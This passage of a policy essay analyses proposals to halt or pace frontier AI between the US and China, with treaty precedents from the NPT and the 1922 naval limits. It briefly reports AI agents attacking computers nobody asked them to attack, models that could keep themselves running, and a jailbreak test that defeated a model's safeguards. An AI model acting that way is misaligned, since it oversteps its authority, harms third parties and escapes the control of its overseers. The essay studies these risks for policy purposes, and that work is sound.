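A halt lasting decades would forgo a great deal of medicine, science and income. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how long the control problem will take to solve. They grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Leaders could end a long halt early, but they would struggle to extend a short one after the technology had moved on. Scher and colleagues also reject the hope that AI systems could quickly solve the control problem, because an AI too weak to be dangerous might not be able to solve it, and one strong enough to solve it might not be trustworthy.

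How a halt ends matters as much to rivals as how long it lasts. If both countries resumed racing, the power shift would return, and so would the motive to prevent it. The proposed conditions for ending the halt include measures against geopolitical instability and a joint, monitored project. Either would help, but the proposal leaves those terms for later leaders to settle, when the two countries' bargaining positions may have changed.

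Critics also fear that governments would abuse the powers a halt requires. Officials would know where the chips are, what most of them are doing and which researchers to watch. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but consider the alternative worse, because a successful race could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. They propose narrow legal powers, public reporting and shared international control as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, would see the surveillance as a certain harm and the concentration of power as a remote one. Shared control would also do little to protect citizens of smaller states if the United States and China agreed.

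### Would the plan still be enough?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today", but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the option of restraint altogether, using a very similar treaty as the test case. He describes fifteen ways this loss could happen, in four groups, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

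| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners learn to defeat the monitoring | Existing chips, or new chip production, become too scattered to track | |
| Training limits | | Developers train large models across many small sites; research bans fail | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone builds one, releases one, or releases one that can keep itself running |
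| Politics | AI companies block limits; states refuse inspection; threats against violators are not credible | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states | |

Barnett found no clear signal that governments could use to tell when a pathway had passed the point of no return. He therefore recommends cheap preparations now, such as requiring companies to report new capabilities, keeping chip-making in a few countries and tracking chips.

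The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling has already lost some of its margin. Even the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites cuts the compute needed to a third each year. At that rate, a model trained at the ceiling in late 2026 would match one that needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier, as much as developers used for DeepSeek-V3. Negotiators could start from a lower figure, and the draft allows for later reductions.

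Models that already exist are a more serious problem, because the draft lets people run them. Scher and colleagues allowed this because, in August 2025, it did not seem obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. In 2026, Barnett still described existing systems as not catastrophically dangerous, and he counts models that could substantially help develop a dangerous successor as catastrophically dangerous. But he co-wrote the 2025 draft, so his view is not an independent check, and he assumes it without testing it. He also warns that AI companies are racing to automate their own research, and developers have released stronger models since he wrote.

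The claim that the plan would suffice is harder to defend in late 2026 than it was a year earlier. If current models can do a substantial share of AI research, a ceiling on training would still let the state with the most chips run the most AI researchers. Bans aimed at human researchers would miss much of that work. Inspectors would have to check what every large data centre was using its models for. Where they could not, the draft would require owners to switch the chips off, which would lose the benefits of existing AI that the draft was meant to preserve.

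Small sites would also be a problem, because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. The largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. A dangerous model of that size would fit within the allowance that the draft leaves unmonitored.

States also could not undo the mistake by deleting the model. Training produces many copies across many chips, and Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. A leader could erase every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival, so the rival would have the same reason to act early as before.

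## The case for the leading state keeping its lead

A leader could not prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, and opponents of limits worry that a follower's secret actions would be just as hard to verify. They conclude that the United States should not give up an advantage in exchange for promises it cannot check. Some of them would refuse all binding limits and build as fast as possible. Others want to slow AI development, but only in ways that leave the United States ahead.

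### Refusing binding limits

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against a treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They say Beijing wants limits on AI because it intends to cheat and because it is behind. They expect that courts would make American companies more or less obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies did not. Since China trails in the best general-purpose models and the hardware that runs them, it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

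They add that if a state stops work on a weapon to comply with a treaty, it will know less about the weapon than a rival that continues in secret, and so may be worse at defending against it.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, wrote most of their middle section on the state of AI. That section is a poor source of facts, but their main argument does not depend on it.

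The argument depends on a view of politics that Dodge and Hochberg share with the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). They summarize Gray as arguing that meaningful limits are politically impossible between adversaries with opposed strategic cultures. They likewise see a rival's goals as a bigger problem than its weapons. If this view is right, states can agree on a treaty only when they have little need for one.

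The commitment problem is a partial answer, because a limit on strength could benefit two governments that still want different things. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles during a deep rivalry, although Dodge and Hochberg call the Soviet and Russian record of compliance extremely poor.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, is friendlier to diplomacy but equally opposed to a treaty. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, advises talking but signing nothing. It describes two ways an agreement can hurt the side that keeps it. The other party can leave openly and build freely, as Japan did when it quit the naval treaties in the 1930s while its former partners still had fleets designed around the limits. Or it can stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when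 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of checking compliance and on how little states lose by defecting. It expects AI to be worse, because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" and lawful research looks the same as forbidden research. The naval example fits this explanation poorly, because governments could count tonnage and Japan left openly, so better counting would not have kept it in. The biological convention fits better, but it had no inspectors, so it shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance with a ban.

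The sooner a leader would detect cheating, the more likely cheating must be before the leader should refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie's payoffs, 1 for a working agreement and 1.5 for victory, give a rough idea of the threshold if the risk of catastrophe is again 10%. A leader with a 60% chance of winning the race expects 0.81 from racing, so it does better under an agreement that both sides keep. If the follower cheats and the leader's chance has dropped to 40% by the time it finds out, the leader expects only 0.54. It should then refuse to sign if it thinks cheating is more than about 41% likely. If its chance would drop to 20%, the threshold is about 26%. If it would discover the cheating before losing any ground, it loses nothing by signing, however likely cheating is.

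On these numbers, Dodge and Hochberg's near-certainty that China would cheat justifies refusing an agreement only if detection would be slow. They expect it to be slow because they think companies' proprietary models make effective verification impossible.

The claim that a slowdown helps whichever state is behind holds only for some kinds of limit. It holds for a ceiling above the follower's present level, because the follower can lawfully advance to it while the leader waits. Under a freeze, or a ceiling that both states have already passed, the follower has no such chance to catch up unless it cheats.

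Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the technology without its cooperation, instead of seeking a treaty. Their aim is "technical overmatch and escalation dominance", meaning superiority at every level a conflict might reach. Denial also requires officials to know where chips are, but they can do much of the tracking at factories and ports instead of inside China.

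### Slowing down while staying ahead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a different case for American leadership. It estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of China's, and argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It says Chinese companies stay close by smuggling chips, renting American chips in other countries and using *distillation* (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). It mainly proposes closing those routes and promoting American AI abroad.

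Part of the argument is that a close race between the two countries would make AI less safe, because companies would feel pressure to release models without taking precautions and governments would hesitate to require any. Anthropic cites tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is evidence that a Chinese model had weaker safeguards, but it does not show that a longer American lead would make anyone more careful. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, several American companies still compete at the frontier, so much of the pressure to hurry would remain.

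Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible" and expects it to go best when the United States has a large advantage. It proposes no limit that both countries would accept. Anthropic also competes with the companies whose chip supply it wants to restrict, so its advice matches its commercial interest. The ChinAI newsletter essay *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the contest will be decided within about two years. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the company now says 2028.

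In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. The statement does not mention China by name, propose a limit or take a position on who should be ahead. It comes closest to the subject when it says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

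The letter's signatories wanted different things from it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of being able to slow down. The letter is evidence that many people in the industry want a way to slow down, but it doesn't show much about whether they would accept parity with China to get it.

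Amodei went further two months later. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this.
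2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Amodei does consider mutual limits with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of agreement in his essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei models it on SALT, the US–Soviet talks of the 1970s on limiting missiles. The column objects that outsiders cannot measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles.

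Amodei also insists that China must not overtake the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he summarised his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, so the top level of his own list looks remote. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

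Under Amodei's plan, the time for a slowdown has to come out of the lead. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. If only democracies slow down, a country that leads by six months and takes an extra year will reach those levels six months after its rival. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Amodei accepts this limit on how far democracies can slow by themselves. A lead of 12 to 24 months would cover the delay he wants, but a country that used all of it for safety would reach critical levels at the same time as its rival. Slower American progress might slow China too, if Chinese companies depend on distillation as much as Anthropic says. Otherwise a long slowdown requires Chinese restraint, which Amodei's chip controls make harder to obtain.

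People who reject limits criticize him from the other side. The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sums up their complaint.

### What Washington has accepted

President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, after his summit with Xi, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred term for AI. The announcement did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

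Analysts told VOA they expect one trigger for a notification to be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, then agree on how serious an event must be before one government notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations would allow. He said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

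The November understanding that humans must take part in military decisions using AI did not change this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and covered major military operations, Reuters reported in The Straits Times. That week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips for China, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. At the Asia-Pacific summit that month, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. Some in Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari called that month for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

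Washington has therefore accepted roughly what R Street recommended: talks, a crisis channel and shared norms for military AI, with no commitment to slow down. It ignored R Street's advice to keep the Treasury out of technical discussions on AI safety.

### Whether keeping a lead is safer than trading it

The commitment problem is about changes in a lead, though arguments for keeping one often treat it as fixed. In the model introduced earlier, if the leader would win a war today with probability 0.6, war is worth 5 to the leader and 3 to the follower. The table shows the most that peace could be worth to the state whose odds are worsening. A restrained rival later takes only what it could have won by fighting, while a grasping one takes as much as it can.

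| Leader's chance of winning, today → next period | State at risk of decline | War today | Peace with a restrained rival | Peace with a grasping rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 → 0.9 (lead grows a lot) | Follower | 3 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 (lead grows a little) | Follower | 3 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 → 0.6 (lead stays the same) | Neither: follower's figures | 3 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| | Neither: leader's figures | 5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
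| 0.6 → 0.5 (leader trades its lead for parity) | Leader | 5 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

Both states prefer peace, even with a grasping rival, only when the lead is steady. Giving up the lead can be dangerous, because the leader then becomes the state that fears the future. But a growing lead is more dangerous, because the follower has no say in whether the leader pulls further ahead, whereas the leader can decline a deal that would give up its lead.

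Anthropic plans to extend the lead from several months to between one and two years, and in its favourable scenario the gap is still widening in 2028. It also says a government could put some new AI abilities into military use within weeks. If so, the shift would be fast as well as large, and both make bargaining harder. An overwhelming advantage might deter aggression once it existed, as Anthropic expects, but the danger comes earlier, while the follower can still act. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to such an advantage and why a better model should decide a contest that also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances.

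A lead of the same length in time can matter more when progress is faster. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every four months. A six-month lead then makes the leader's systems about 2.8 times as capable as its rival's, and an 18-month lead makes them about 23 times as capable. If both countries slowed until doubling took eight months, the six-month lead would amount to a factor of only 1.7, so a shared slowdown would make an existing lead less threatening. But if the lead also widened to 18 months, the factor would be 4.8, which is more than the six-month lead gives at full speed.

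The idea that the United States should get ahead first and negotiate afterwards creates another difficulty. Anthropic says democracies need a lead to obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. A state that is behind can read that as a warning that its terms will get worse, which gives it a reason to act now.

A leader could reduce the follower's fear without giving up its lead by guaranteeing the follower's sovereignty, above all the security of its nuclear deterrent. Such a guarantee is compatible with Amodei's argument for keeping the lead, but much less so with Dodge and Hochberg's, because a state that seeks superiority at every level of conflict will not want to leave its rival a secure deterrent.

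These arguments leave open which state people should want to be ahead. Anthropic fears that a Chinese lead would spread automated surveillance and repression, and someone who shares that fear may accept a higher risk of war to prevent it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions the premise, behind much of the American debate, that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI wins. If that premise is wrong, keeping a lead is less dangerous, but the leading state also loses less by trading it away.

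The New Indian Express describes a race model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. According to the column, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not if its chip supply is cut. The incident channel would then be more useful than its modest terms suggest, if the two governments use it to tell each other how badly their own systems have gone wrong.

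## Whether a freeze that preserves a lead can be legitimate

Fear of a catastrophe might persuade a state that is behind in AI to stop racing, but a freeze would also require it to accept second place. Whether it should accept depends partly on whether the freeze is legitimate, meaning that the lagging state has good reason to regard the terms as fair. Legitimacy is separate from acceptability, which is whether that state will sign the agreement and stay in it.

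### What China and poorer states have asked for

China's fullest statement of its position is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which came out of a conference in Shanghai that July. Most of its thirteen points are about expansion, through more data centres, fewer barriers to technology, and help for poorer countries that want to build their own AI. On safety, the plan supports risk testing, rules graded by level of risk, and sharing information about threats. It contains no cap, ratio or slowdown.

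China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". A freeze that holds one state at 10 million chips and another at 2 million violates that principle, whereas an equal ceiling respects it, at least on paper, because every state may build up to the same level.

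In a July speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for measures to prevent loss of control of AI, opposed placing one country's security above that of others, and warned against "new historical injustice in AI". In DigiChina's collection of specialists' comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but she is not sure he means what Western safety researchers mean by it.

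Beijing had to respond more directly in September 2026, when Amodei and other American executives called for a slowdown. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun first replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He gave a fuller answer the next day, reported by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). He said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against loss of control. He also said that a few countries or companies acting alone could hardly find a workable solution, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

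Global Times was blunter, according to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, a Bosnian edition of a Forbes report. The newspaper said Amodei's plan was to choke China's development first, to widen the gap, and only then open conditional talks about slowing down. This reading of Amodei is uncharitable, but it is not far from Anthropic's own argument that democracies need a lead to get favourable terms.

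Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a calmer version of the complaint after the presidents' May summit. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) notes that Treasury Secretary Bessent had said the United States could discuss AI with China because the United States was in the lead. The researchers expect China to talk about safety, but not to accept American permission to buy certain chips as a substitute for fair market access.

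Poorer countries have mostly asked for a larger share of AI. In 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity. In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, Ethiopia and Indonesia as well as China, defended every country's right to benefit from the technology. These texts are weak evidence of how the same governments would vote on a freeze, because they gave up nothing by supporting them.

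Countries with few chips would also have different interests from China's. If the United States and China froze at 10 million and 2 million chips and applied the rule to everyone, a country with 20,000 would be stuck at one five-hundredth of the leader's stock, and China would be among the countries the freeze favoured. Chinese officials are sensitive to the charge of protecting such a privilege. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries. Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, which is useful but does not replace computing power.

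### What a freeze would take away

A Chinese company that matches the best American model today breaks no rule, but under a freeze it could be in violation, and other states would have grounds to punish it. The freeze would turn a lead that the follower might have closed within a few years into a legal entitlement for the state that proposed the freeze. This is the main objection to a freeze, and it is serious, but how much the follower loses depends on how the gap would have changed without one.

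Suppose the leader has 10 million chips and adds 25% a year, while the follower has 2 million and adds 75%. After four years the follower would have about 77% as many chips as the leader. A freeze at the start would hold it at 20%, a large loss. If the growth rates were reversed, the follower would have about 5% as many chips after four years, so the same freeze would protect it.

The commitment problem concerns the case in which the leader would otherwise pull away, so a freeze mainly holds back the leader. People who call a freeze unfair to China usually assume that China would otherwise catch up. Each government's advisers may believe the forecast that favors their own side. The Fudan researchers cite Stanford University's finding that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark, while Anthropic thinks the United States can extend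 its lead. If both governments are confident, each will see a freeze as a sacrifice.

### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, sorts states into two legal classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state that joins must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

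In exchange, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires states that can share equipment and knowledge to do so. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty froze the number of states allowed to have nuclear weapons, but not the size of their arsenals. A freeze on AI chips would be stricter in that respect, because it would stop the leader from adding any. But it would constrain a close rival that was catching up, whereas most members of the treaty agreed not to build weapons they had never started working on. China's position in AI is closest to that of states that had the ability and a reason to build a bomb.

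India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have let China keep its weapons while India promised to have none. China had beaten India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. India sought security guarantees from the existing nuclear powers but got none that satisfied it. It argued that a fair treaty would place balanced duties on states with and without the bomb. India tested a device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power after further tests in 1998.

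In 1963, when China was about a year from its first nuclear test, it denounced a ban on tests in the atmosphere as a fraud that would preserve the existing powers' monopoly. It attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty in similar terms, then joined it in 1992 as one of the five members with the privileged status of nuclear-weapon state. In 1996 it signed a ban on all nuclear tests, weeks after its own last test.

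The treaty was just as unequal as before, but China's place in it was now secure. In DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes a similar pattern in AI, where officials treated the safety of the most powerful models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and have taken it more seriously as Chinese models approach the frontier. A smaller gap may therefore make limits easier for Beijing to accept, but the technology's dangers could grow while the gap narrows.

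### Consent and pressure

Defenders of an unequal freeze can say that nobody would be forced to sign it. About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most had good reasons to. Argentina and Brazil had long rejected it as discriminatory, but after they opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors, Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Each had become confident that its neighbour would not build a bomb, and that mattered more to it than the privileges the treaty gives five distant powers.

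Some states accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty less freely than others. South Korea ratified it in 1975 while Washington was pressing Seoul to abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme. A signature is weaker evidence that a treaty is fair if the state proposing the treaty has made it hard to refuse.

The United States already restricts China's supply of chips, which would raise doubts about whether China had freely consented to an AI freeze. A state is normally free to refuse to sell its own products, so the restrictions alone would not make China's consent worthless. But the Cairo Review says the American controls of 2022 also drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. If the United States offered to lift controls like those in return for a freeze, China would have some reason to think it was being asked to make a concession to end a harm that Washington had caused.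 Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), asks what cooperation on safety would even look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

### Paying the follower

A leader could instead compensate the follower for what it gives up. In the model used earlier, a follower with a 0.4 chance of winning could secure 0.3 of the prize per period by fighting, and one with a 0.5 chance could secure 0.4. If peaceful settlements roughly follow what each side could win by force, a follower that expects to catch up loses 0.1 of the prize per period by agreeing to a freeze, and should accept no less than that in compensation. If it sees only a 50% chance of catching up, the minimum falls to 0.05. If it also expects to receive only half of what the leader promises, the leader would have to promise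 0.1.

When both sides agree on the forecast, the leader gains from the freeze exactly what the follower loses. If the leader fully compensates the follower, its only remaining benefit is the removal of whatever danger the race carried. Willingness to compensate in full is therefore a good test of whether a leader wants the freeze mainly for safety, because one that mainly wants to stay ahead would be giving up the advantage it was after.

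The nuclear states partly kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Japan, South Korea and others built large nuclear power industries under international inspection, and poorer members received technical help. But India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. Supplier states responded by tightening controls, especially on the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and many poorer members complained that this broke the promise in Article IV. In 2008, at American urging, the same suppliers exempted India from their main restriction. India could now buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty, which made the reward for joining look much less valuable.

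AI chips would also be awkward compensation for the follower, because they would help it break out of the freeze. Conditions on the chips can also undermine the offer, as Washington's recent attempt to sell some shows. Fudan researchers at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance cite a May 2026 Reuters report that the United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to around ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 for each. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Nvidia had delivered none by the time the researchers wrote. Shared access to models, on the terms described earlier, would be more dependable compensation.

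### Duties for the leader, and an end date

The five nuclear powers' record on Article VI is harder to defend. By published estimates, the world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, about 70,000 in 1986 and around 12,000 now. The five have therefore made large cuts, but only after eighteen years of growth. Most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow, and pressure from other treaty members probably contributed little. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must both pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. Nobody could make them do so, because Article VI has no numbers, dates or penalties.

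The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which members would choose whether to extend it permanently or for fixed periods. This gave members without nuclear weapons some leverage until 1995, when the treaty was made permanent, without a vote, as part of a package. The nuclear states undertook to complete a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996 and supported early talks on ending production of material for bombs. The conference also called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The test ban opened for signature on time but has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. There is still no treaty on bomb material and no Middle Eastern zone. Members without nuclear weapons gave up their chance to let the treaty lapse before they received most of what they were promised in return.

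A follower in AI should insist that a freeze end on a set date unless the follower agrees to renew it. Otherwise the freeze could become permanent without its consent. But as the date approaches, the follower's motive to act early returns. A duty that takes effect during the freeze, such as moving the two sides' allowances closer together each year, avoids both problems. A leader that rejected every such schedule would find it hard to call the freeze temporary.

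### A danger that everyone shares

If continued AI development might kill everyone, a freeze also benefits those who are behind, so it needs much less justification. But the shared danger does not settle who should be ahead afterwards. Scher and colleagues' low ceiling on training would address the same danger with equal rules for new models. Supporters of a freeze that preserves the lead would have to show that equal rules were unworkable or too slow.

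The Chinese government also fears the leader's existing capabilities. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses at scale and carry out complex hacking, KPBS reported. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. A freeze at today's levels would leave that threat in place and limit China's ability to respond to it.

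A freeze is also easier to defend if its proposer would accept the same terms when behind. Amodei would not accept a freeze that left China ahead, since he insists that China must not take the lead. His argument depends on which government is ahead, so he cannot expect it to persuade Beijing.

### Fair treaties and accepted treaties

States have mostly kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it falls short on most of these tests. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. Nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy worried in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty is not the only reason, because many members never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection.

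Resentment has also had effects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, and 122 states voted in 2017 for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for every country on equal terms. No nuclear-armed state has joined the newer treaty, although it is much fairer.

An AI freeze could therefore be unfair and still win China's agreement, if China feared falling much further behind. China would probably stop supporting it once that fear passed, much as Japan came to reject the naval ratio it had accepted in 1922. Argentina and Brazil could reassure each other, but China would have no similar reassurance because the country it worries about most would keep the lead. The follower would be most willing to sign when the leader is pulling away quickly, but that is also when the leader has the least reason to offer a freeze, unless it is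 frightened of its own systems.

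## What the naval ratios of 1922 to 1936 achieved

Japan accepted an unequal limit on its battle fleet in 1922, largely kept to it for fourteen years and then abandoned it. This is some of the best evidence on how long a lagging state will accept a ratio that keeps it behind.

The Washington Naval Treaty mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. Most admirals still expected these ships to decide a war at sea, and in 1921 the three strongest navies all planned to build more. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) describes a Japanese plan for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old, and an American plan for a "Navy Second to None".

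Britain and Japan were running out of money. British output fell by 9.7% in 1921 (Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*), and the armed forces were taking nearly half of Japan's budget. The United States could have afforded a race much better than either, and Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, thought it a foregone conclusion that Japan could not keep up. So the United States was the rising state, and it offered to limit its own rise. President Warren Harding also had a threat ready. He told a journalist off the record that the United States would join the race if the others refused.

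### How Hughes arrived at 5:5:3

Charles Evans Hughes, Harding's secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted each country to give up. The Tampa Times reported a total of 66 capital ships and 1,878,043 tons. In the published proposal, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the American share includes all 15 capital ships the United States was then building, on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

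Hughes explained his method that month in a telegram, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. His experts measured each navy by its capital-ship tonnage and counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done. A half-built ship counted as half its tonnage, according to a news cable kept by the National Library of New Zealand. By this measure, Japan's strength was nearer 50% of America's than 60%, and Hughes said he had offered 60% to be generous. He refused to discuss what each country needed for its defence, because every navy could argue that it needed more and the race would start again.

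Existing strength sounds like a neutral basis, but the result depends heavily on which ships are counted. The tonnages in the American proposal and the treaty give quite different shares for Japan:

| Ships counted | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished ships, including Japan's new battleship *Mutsu* | 728,390 | 493,328 | 68% |
| All finished ships, without the *Mutsu* | 728,390 | 459,528 | 63% |
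| Newer finished ships, plus the new ships due for scrapping at full size | 1,118,650 | 588,800 | 53% |
| Treaty totals | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |

Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of American strength, and counting only finished ships would have given them nearly that. Hughes's method also counted unfinished ships, which favoured the United States because it had so many in the yards. Japan still gained, as the third row shows. If both countries had completed the new ships on Hughes's list, Japan's modern fleet would have fallen to about 53% of America's, and Japan could not have paid for much more.

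### What the treaty limited

The signed text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It set these limits, in tons:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy | Largest ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 | 35,000 | 16-inch |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 27,000, or 33,000 for up to two | 8-inch |
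| Other warships | No total | No total | No total | No total | No total | 10,000 | 8-inch |

The capital-ship totals applied to the fleets that countries would have after replacing their old ships. Until then, each country kept the ships the treaty listed by name, which left Japan with only about 57% of the American tonnage once the United States had finished two ships it was allowed to complete. Countries could replace a ship when it was twenty years old, but apart from two new British battleships and a small allowance for France and Italy, none could start building a capital ship until November 1931. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended this "holiday" to the end of 1936 and cut the American, British and Japanese fleets to 15, 15 and 9 capital ships.

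Each country had six months to make its surplus ships useless for war by removing their guns, ammunition, range-finders and radios, and either their armour or their engines. Within eighteen months it had to sink them or break them up, though it could turn one into a target. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, navies scrapped their ships exactly as the treaty directed.

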